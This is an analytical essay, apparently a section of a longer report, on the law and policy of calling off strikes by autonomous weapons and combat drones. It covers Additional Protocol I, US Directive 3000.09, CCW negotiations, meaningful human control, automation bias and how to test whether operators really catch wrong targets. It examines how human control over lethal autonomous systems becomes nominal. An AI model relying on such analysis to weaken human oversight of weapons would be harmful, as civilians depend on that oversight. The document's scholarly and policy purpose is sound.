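The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or has special protection, as a hospital does. The duty also applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

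An operator who recognises the bus after approving the strike must therefore call it off if they can. If the vehicle really were a launcher and a bus pulled up beside it, the operator would have to weigh the likely deaths against the value of destroying the launcher, and might lawfully continue. This judgement takes longer than recognising a bus, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

The rule allows an attack to be "suspended", so a pause can satisfy it. If an operator has only a mild doubt, it may not be "apparent" that the vehicle is a bus, but the same article also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Pausing gives the operator time to check.

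The article does not specify who must cancel. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it said it understood the duty to apply only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, an analyst who notices the bus but cannot cancel the strike does not break the rule. The passengers' safety then depends on how quickly the analyst's warning reaches someone who can. That kind of relay took minutes on the USS Gettysburg.

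The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards a version of the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. In the ICRC's wording, each side must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

### Does anyone have to build the stop?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 57 requires states to build weapons that let people call off a strike, or only requires people to use whatever means they have to stop one.

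The argument for the narrower reading is that the cancellation rule covers conduct during an attack and does not mention design. Armies have long used weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells. Nobody could have diverted the 500-pound JDAM in the Joint Chiefs' example during its 27-second fall, yet few lawyers would call that bomb unlawful. If the rule required an abort function, most of the world's bombs and shells would be illegal, and the states that ratified the protocol clearly did not intend that.

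The argument for a broader duty relies on other parts of the protocol. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. A state that builds an aircraft nobody can stop has made it harder for its own forces to obey the cancellation rule. The comparison with shells becomes weaker as the weapon's flight gets longer. If nobody can reach a loitering munition during a nine-hour search, it is beyond human control for 1,200 times as long as that JDAM.

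The narrower reading of the cancellation rule is more convincing, but it gives designers less freedom than it seems to, because the protocol also prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. A weapon that searched for targets for hours and could not be stopped would be very hard to use lawfully anywhere civilians might go, though it might be lawful against warships in the open sea.

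The answer also depends on what is feasible. Britain has said it understands "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A CCA already has a radio link and software that can hold fire, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a command to cancel before weapon release was impractical. The arguments are more evenly balanced after release, because fitting every bomb with a data link costs money and an enemy can jam the link.

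### Who has to notice?

The phrase "becomes apparent" is harder to apply if nobody is watching. If jamming cuts the link just after approval, the aircraft's camera may record the bus's windows without anyone seeing them. It is unclear whether anything has then become apparent in the legal sense, and no court seems to have ruled on the question.

One view is that the duty to call off a strike arises only when a person knows of a reason to do so. Draft text from expert talks in Geneva partly supports this view, stating that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". But if only actual knowledge counted, an air force could reduce its legal duties by showing its operators less information.

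Another answer is to ask what a reasonable commander would have known after taking all feasible steps to check. Under that standard, an air force with a working video link would have a poor excuse for assigning nobody to watch it. But not every visible detail would count as "apparent". The inspector general found no violation of the law in the Kabul strike, even though a child was visible on the video before launch.

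If the aircraft's computer changed a target's label from "launcher" to "bus" and the aircraft fired anyway, the state's equipment had the information but its personnel did not. It would probably be difficult to convict the operator of a crime, but much easier to argue that the state was responsible for fielding an aircraft that fired despite the new label.

Governments have discussed a closely related question at talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked whether the law always requires direct oversight while a weapon selects and attacks a target, or whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon starts to select targets.

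Indirect control can be enough for a strike on a radar station on an empty hillside. It is much less convincing for a strike on a road, because facts that require cancelling the strike may appear only after the last human check. If commanders know that nobody will be watching, the sensible way to follow the rule is to instruct the aircraft in advance when to cancel. A short time limit on approvals would partly achieve this, as would an order to hold fire if a parked vehicle starts to move.

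### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. A commander could exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon select and attack targets alone. The directive does not ban weapons of that kind, but most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

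Just Security points out that the standard does not require operators to control a weapon constantly, and that "appropriate" has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack and a drone watching a parked vehicle need different rules. But an engineer cannot test a design against the phrase, and two reviewers could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about the same aircraft.

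The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every CCA weapon release is therefore stricter than the directive. Future Air Force leaders could drop the promise and, with senior approval, still comply with the directive.

The directive has a more specific rule about ending attacks. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, and changed the wording in 2023:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
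| Limits on the attack | A timeframe that matches what the commander and operator intended | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints that match what they intended |
| If the weapon cannot stay within them | End the attack, or "seek" more human input before continuing | End the attack, or "obtain" more operator input before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon does this | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |

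The limit on area is an improvement because a weapon can strike within the intended time but in the wrong place. The change from "seek" to "obtain" may matter even more when the link is down. A manufacturer might have argued that the 2012 wording let an aircraft send a request, get no answer and carry on, but the 2023 wording requires an answer before the aircraft continues. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" loosens the requirement, but it is also more realistic, because testing cannot guarantee what software will do in a war.

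This rule would probably not have saved the bus, because the bus was still within any likely limits on time and area. A lawyer might count "attack only launchers" as another operational constraint, but that would probably not have helped either, because the software had labelled the bus a launcher. The rule works much better for the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

The rule also applies when the weapon cannot keep to its limits, not when an operator orders it to stop. For operator control, the 2023 directive requires clear procedures for trained operators "to activate and deactivate system functions", but deactivating a function, such as automatic searching, may not stop an attack that has already begun. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but weapons outside that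 category can also be approved.

The US Defense Department's revised directive on autonomy in weapons systems still requires operators and commanders to follow the law of war, according to the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Operators may therefore have a legal duty to stop a strike even where the directive gives them no specific means to do so.

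### Exceptions and reviews

The directive excludes munitions that the operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided weapons as an example. A Hellfire that a sensor operator steers with a laser therefore seems to fall outside the directive. The directive does not address the case where software on an autonomous aircraft holds the laser on the target, but the exclusion would be harder to justify there, since nobody would be guiding the missile by hand.

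Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior officials check that it meets the rule on ending attacks. Their checklist for fielding omits this rule but covers human judgment, realistic testing and deactivation procedures. Repeating the check before fielding would be safer, because a weapon designed to end an attack may fail to do so when signals are jammed.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver paragraph omits that exception, though another part of the directive still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews. The waiver does not cover the general policy that weapons must end an attack or obtain operator input.

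The 2023 revision also exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against attack by other equipment. The comparable exemption in 2012 covered only installations and platforms with people in or on them. A CCA that used veto control to shoot down a missile aimed at another CCA might now qualify, but one that hunted launchers on a road would not, except under a very broad reading of "defending."

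### The missing 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by 5 December, so there is no revised rule on ending attacks to compare with the 2023 one. The Pentagon may be late or may have finished an update without releasing it.

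The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update will contain. It does not mention ending an attack, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An abort button would meet that definition, but a software fix made a week after the strike might also meet it.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid revision if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as the centre of a wider dispute in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI to drop bombs.

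Congress could settle part of this question by writing the rule into law, as the proposed five-second minimum would do for decision time. A president can order a directive changed within 90 days, but needs Congress to change a statute.

### Limits set by contract

Anthropic sought assurances in its terms with the Pentagon that the military would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web (October 2026) recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in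 August.

The June memorandum makes such limits harder to set. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of the memorandum, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations describes this rule as widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

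The memorandum also orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This rules out a remote off switch controlled by the manufacturer, but not one controlled by the operator. The distinction makes military sense, because a company that could ground an air force during a war would have enormous power over it. A contract is also a weak way to protect the bus, because it binds only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy similar software from another.

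### "Governable" AI, British policy and China's proposal

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and included them in the 2023 directive. One principle is that AI should be "governable", which means people must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

This principle comes closer than the rule on time and area to requiring an abort that would spare the bus. Attacking a bus is plainly unintended, even if the software is running exactly as written. But the principle sets no deadline, so an air force that could not shut down a faulty aircraft until 20 minutes after the strike could reasonably claim to have complied.

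In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence committed itself to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision, or control through settings that people choose beforehand. The second option permits a weapon that nobody can call off. The rules of engagement that British forces used in 2016 were stricter, because they required a person to authorise each target.

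China suggested in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks that states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five features of such a weapon:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn and expand its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

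China is unusual in including the lack of a way to stop a weapon in its definition of what should be banned. But the ban seems to cover only weapons with all five features in the definition. A manufacturer could avoid it by adding a way to stop the weapon that worked only for the first minute of a nine-hour flight. Probably no military wants a weapon with all five features anyway, so countries could accept the ban without giving up much.

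China's description of an "acceptable" autonomous weapon is far more demanding, because people should be able to suspend the weapon at any time. Hardly any missile could meet this standard in its last second of flight. Many weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the proposal, probably including most autonomous combat aircraft.

### The draft international text

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, lists measures that states should take to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Two of them bear directly on stopping a strike:

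- **Deactivation.** States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **Mission limits.** The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.

Because of the words "and/or", a weapon that switched itself off after two hours could comply even if no operator could reach it during that time. The draft does not define "timely". For the bus, deactivation would be timely only if it came before the missile was too close to turn away.

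The draft may not apply to the bus example. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, so an aircraft under consent control would normally fall outside it. That exclusion is defensible, because negotiators need to limit what they regulate. But adding an operator who approves whatever the software proposes could exempt an aircraft from the agreement without making it any safer. The draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only for the weapons it covers.

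The deactivation measure was still under discussion in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the points negotiators should keep. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

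### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for rules ensuring that people supervise autonomous weapons and can intervene and deactivate them in time. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control and begin negotiating a binding treaty. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

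The ICRC explains the restriction with the example of a civilian bus. An army might borrow the bus to carry soldiers, which can make it a lawful target for a while. If the bus returns to civilian use before the strike, an autonomous weapon might still hit it because its information is out of date. The risk is lower with a tank, which does not turn back into a civilian object in the same way.

The restriction would protect the bus in the ICRC's example but not the one under the trees. A missile launcher is military by nature, so an aircraft could lawfully hunt for launchers and still mistake a bus for one. The ICRC also supports testing in realistic and varied conditions, which is more relevant to that mistake, and wants states to keep the requirement that a weapon identify, select and attack targets predictably and reliably.

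The restriction would have a military disadvantage. If an enemy moved missiles in ordinary lorries, autonomous weapons would not be allowed to attack the lorries. Forces could still attack them with weapons that people control directly, but jamming affects those weapons most.

### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons but did not commit to making them binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal negotiations on a rulebook, but did not succeed.

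Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block an agreement because the CCW decides by consensus. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

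Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could focus on either what it achieved or what it lacked. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both reactions are fair, because the talks have moved from drafting elements of an agreement to working out a possible accord, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons can still reject any wording on deactivation that would force them to change a design.

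Countries that want a binding rule sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. They would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but neither country joined those two treaties, and both would probably stay out of this one.

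## How can real control be told from nominal control?

An operator has real control over a strike if they would try to stop it when the target is wrong, and would succeed. Control is nominal if the operator is formally able to stop the strike but in practice cannot or does not. The two can look identical to an observer because most of the targets the software proposes are correct, and operators approve those in either case.

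Philosophers and lawyers discuss the difference between real and nominal control under the name "meaningful human control". *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) traces the phrase to a 2013 proposal by the campaign group Article 36.

### Tracking and tracing

The standard philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person there may lack the information or the options to influence what happens. They propose two conditions:

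- **Tracking.** The whole system, including its operators and displays, responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts behind them. If a reason to hold fire appears, the system holds fire.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

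Tracking concerns what would happen if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake. It did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

An operator's approvals can be correct only because the software happens to be right. Suppose an operator approves every real launcher because the software has drawn a box marked "launcher" around it. The same operator would approve a bus if the software marked it that way. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies this reasoning to a soldier whose data feed shows civilians near a target. An enemy has faked the feed, but civilians happen to be there anyway. The soldier correctly believes that civilians are present, but would have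 believed it even if the street had been empty.

Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent and means well. The programmers may know that their software confuses buses with launchers under trees, but assume commanders will allow for it. The commanders may accept responsibility for the strikes, but believe the software is more reliable than it is. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that would lead them to fix the problem.

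The account does not guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions. It also sets no threshold for how responsive a system has to be, because that depends on the system's purpose. For example, an operator who catches half of all wrong targets is tracking the facts to some extent, but the account does not determine whether that is enough.

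### When approval becomes a formality

Bode and Watts looked for meaningful control in weapons that militaries already use. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and closely studied the human role in four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Operators often formally kept the final decision, but this decision was "in practice often meaningless".

Successive software updates moved crews from controlling the weapon to monitoring it, although no one had planned this change. This left them with little to do on a normal day and an extremely hard judgement to make when something went wrong.

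According to Bode and Watts, an operator needs three things besides the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, and know enough about the surrounding situation. The operator must also be able to question the system's choice, for example by comparing it with a separate source of intelligence. The operator in the bus example has an abort button but might have none of the other three.

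A legal requirement for human approval does not prevent control from being nominal. Since 1987, US law has barred missile defence systems such as the Patriot from using lethal force without an "affirmative human decision". Bode and Watts point out that nobody has defined the phrase. They quote Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot, as saying that "a warm body" at the control station is enough to meet the requirement.

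The four detailed cases were all disasters, so they cannot show how often control is nominal. But a crew that does not know the software's weaknesses would not learn them just by having more time.

### Who takes the blame

The operator with the abort button may take the blame for a strike they had little chance of stopping. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology at their own expense.

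In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. But in the days after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Some of the blame may have been fair, because the driver may have been looking down, but Uber had designed the system to rely on a person to brake.

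Elish describes a related problem with aircraft autopilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot is left to blame. The proposed five-second minimum for autonomous weapons could have the same effect. An aircraft that gave its operator five seconds would comply with the law, so a strike on the bus would look like operator error.

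Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine or its maker rather than the technicians. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already found the cause. A combat aircraft that recorded exactly what its operator saw would give investigators a better chance of doing the same.

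Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, asked in an interview for Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) whether the responsible person was the user, the designer, the tester or someone in the chain of command. He did not choose between them.

A reasonable test is to give other trained operators the same picture and the same number of seconds to decide. If nine in ten also approve the attack on the bus, most of the fault lies with the people who designed or accepted the arrangement.

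### The case against waiting for a person

Kendall has also argued against relying on human intervention. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* (2023) reports a speech in which Kendall said that time was the critical factor on the battlefield and that AI would act much faster than people. A person could supervise the AI, Kendall said, but "if you try to intervene you are going to lose."

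This argument, like the case for veto control, is strong for fast threats but much weaker for a vehicle parked under trees. It also describes nominal control almost exactly, since the supervisor may watch but cannot risk acting. If Kendall is right about some kinds of combat, air forces should not count the supervisor as a safeguard there and would have to rely on limits set beforehand.

In July 2026 Kendall made a different argument, based on accuracy. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) quotes him as saying that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it". He added that the military had to be confident that the AI was better, and called for testing.

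The argument that a more accurate machine would kill fewer civilians is harder to dismiss. But it compares the AI with a person working alone, and the usual alternative is an AI whose choices a person checks. Suppose the software is wrong about 20 targets in 1,000 and a person working alone would be wrong about 50. The person might still catch 10 of the software's 20 errors if the two tend to make different mistakes. Removing the person would then double the number of wrong strikes.

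Removing the person makes sense if their checks catch very few errors, take too long, or cause too many valid targets to be missed. Air forces can measure all three.

### Control through limits set beforehand

Some writers argue that control lies mainly in the commander's decision to deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this view by the legal scholar Roorda, who argues that NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control even if no operator takes part in the attack. Roorda reasons that commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that commanders who ignore the procedures are clearly responsible for the result.

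Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests how commanders could make such decisions well. Before deploying a weapon, they would write an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives that tell doctors how to treat patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would first study the system in trials and simulations, slowing down fast engagements to think through each decision and speeding up slow ones to stay focused.

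This has an advantage because a commander with a week, a legal adviser and a set of simulations can think far more carefully than an operator with seven seconds.

There are several objections:

- **Understanding.** Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance. But they doubt that following today's procedures ensures that commanders understand these weapons. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider, which includes whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.
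- **Experience.** Air defence crews already work under limits on what their weapons may attack, where and when. Bode and Watts found that such limits can fail.
- **Consent.** A patient who signs a care directive is deciding about their own treatment. The bus passengers would have had no say in the commander's directive.
- **Foresight.** The rule to hold fire if a parked vehicle starts to move would have protected the bus, but only if somebody had thought to put it in the directive.

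Other scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. That would help when circumstances change after the commander signs the directive, provided that the person checks the current circumstances before deciding.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) defines direct control as an operator's power to override a machine, and indirect control as justified trust in how the machine will perform. It quotes a US delegation to the Geneva talks as saying that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement, and that automation can itself carry out human judgement. That is a fair criticism of relying on buttons alone, but a commander who signs a directive without understanding it can exercise just as little judgement. An air force that relies on direct control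 should show that its operators stop wrong strikes. One that relies on indirect control should show that the aircraft keeps to its limits, and that those limits prevent it from attacking civilian vehicles such as buses.

### Giving control a score

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) says that the literature on meaningful human control has lacked a scored test with a pass mark. It proposes one for cyber weapons. The test rates five features from 0 to 1 and combines them into a weighted total.

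| Feature | Weight | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody has documented how the weapon behaves | Studies cover its behaviour in all intended conditions |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The user cannot tell what it will target | The user can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | A named operator can abort at any time |
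| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as it is visible | People have hours or more to step in |
| Audit | 0.10 | No record of each action survives | An outside body can review the records |

A system scores 0.5 out of 1 for override if its abort command needs a channel that may be unavailable in use. This would apply to a collaborative combat aircraft whose command link an enemy can jam.

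The weights are illustrative, and a weighted total can hide a fatal weakness. A weapon with no abort function but full marks on every other feature would score 0.70, higher than any of the 11 real cyber operations that Nayak and colleagues rated. They recommend also checking each feature separately.

A combat aircraft would also need an operator who can recognise a wrong target, which the list leaves out. The score covers whether a person can stop the weapon, but an operator with a perfect abort button, plenty of time and complete records could still approve everything.

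### Four tests

An assessor could test for real control with trained crews, their normal displays and weapons that cannot fire.

| Test | What the assessor measures | A sign of nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong targets | The share that operators reject | They reject wrong targets about as often as right ones |
| Stop time | Seconds from the error appearing on screen to a confirmed safe state | Most stops arrive after the decision window closes |
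| Jamming | What the aircraft does when the link fails at each stage | An attack continues after the approval should have lapsed |
| Abort records | Who aborted, why, and what happened afterwards | Aborts are rare, and operators who make them suffer for it |

*Planted wrong targets* test tracking directly, because they change the facts while keeping the software's label. They should be mistakes the software really makes. A bus parked in the open would be too easy to spot and would make the operators look better than they are.

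The test also needs to be large. If operators catch 10 of 20 planted wrong targets, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to about 43% to 57%. Wrong targets also have to be rare, because operators who expect one in every four proposals to be wrong will look much harder than they would on a normal mission. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a test with 200 wrong targets needs 10,000 proposals. At 30 seconds each, that is about 83 hours of checking, or roughly four hours for each of 20 crews. An air force could manage this, but the test would measure the crews' average performance and reveal little about any one crew.

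*Stop time* trials should also record the share of errors that operators noticed but could not stop in time. If that share is high, operators need more time to abort more than they need training.

Jamming trials should cut the link before approval, between approval and release, and after release if the weapon takes commands in flight. The assessor should also freeze the video without warning, because an operator who keeps supervising a picture that is ten seconds old has lost control without knowing it.

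*Abort records* are the only one of these tests that covers real missions, but they leave out the errors that nobody caught. An outside body should therefore also review a random sample of approved strikes. Reviewers will often be unable to tell whether the target of an aborted strike was real, because the vehicle has driven away. They should record those cases as unknown rather than count them against the operator.

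The first three tests are best run before an air force buys the aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

The US Air Force's announcements of its two CCA missile firings in 2026 do not include how often operators caught errors, how long it took to stop an attack, or any results under jamming. The public experiments on automation bias did not use trained CCA crews or real targeting displays.

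The Patriot's history suggests that a military can plan such tests and still learn little from them. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army asked experts to run a series of training tests, partly to secure human control of the system. Bode and Watts report that the tests did not go as planned, repeated many of the known problems, and never led to significant changes in Patriot training overall.

### Why most aborts look like mistakes

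Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. An operator catches half of the wrong ones and also wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 real ones:

- 10 warranted aborts (half of 20)
- 49 unwarranted aborts (5% of 980)
- 59 aborts in total, of which about one in six is warranted

This operator halves the number of wrong strikes, from 20 to 10. But a commander reviewing the aborts would find that five out of six had spared a real target. The harm from a mistaken abort is also easier to see than the benefit of a correct one, because a spared launcher may fire the next day, while perhaps nobody ever confirms that a spared bus was a bus.

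The commander will therefore be tempted to tell the operator to abort less often. Suppose the operator then rejects only 10 real targets and 4 wrong ones. The number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 16, yet the operator's judgement seems to have improved because the share of aborts that are warranted rises from 17% to 29%.

The commander's complaint may still be reasonable. The original operator aborted strikes on about five real launchers for every wrong strike prevented, and that could be too many if the launchers were about to fire at a city. A pause option would reduce that number. If a second look confirmed 40 of the 49 real targets and none of the 10 wrong ones, 19 aborts would remain, 10 of them warranted.

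Air forces should also avoid judging operators by how many of their aborts turn out to be warranted. Operators have a strong reason to approve if they know that a wrong abort will count against them but a wrong approval will look like the software's mistake.

### What a 98% approval rate hides

Operators' approval rate does not by itself show whether they are really checking the software's proposals. If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, an operator who made no mistakes would approve exactly 98%, and so, on average, would someone who rejected 2% at random. A 98% approval rate therefore does not establish that operators are really checking, as an air force might claim, or that they are rubber-stamping, as a critic might.

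| Operator | Approval rate | Wrong targets rejected (of 20) | Real targets rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects 2% at random | 98% | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average |
| Catches half, as above | 94.1% | 10 | 49 |
| The same operator under pressure | 98.6% | 4 | 10 |

The operator with the 94.1% approval rate prevents about 25 times as many wrong strikes as the one who rejects targets at random. Pressure to abort less often moves that operator's approval rate closer to the perfect checker's but makes their work worse.

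An assessor can tell the operators apart only by counting their rejections of wrong targets and real targets separately. The perfect checker rejects every wrong target and no real ones. The random one rejects 2% of each, so their decisions don't depend on what the target is. The operator who catches half of the wrong targets also rejects 5% of the real ones, and under pressure these figures fall to 20% and 1%.

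An air force can calculate these rates from a test with planted targets, but not from its wartime approval records alone, because in a war nobody has a complete list of which targets were wrong.
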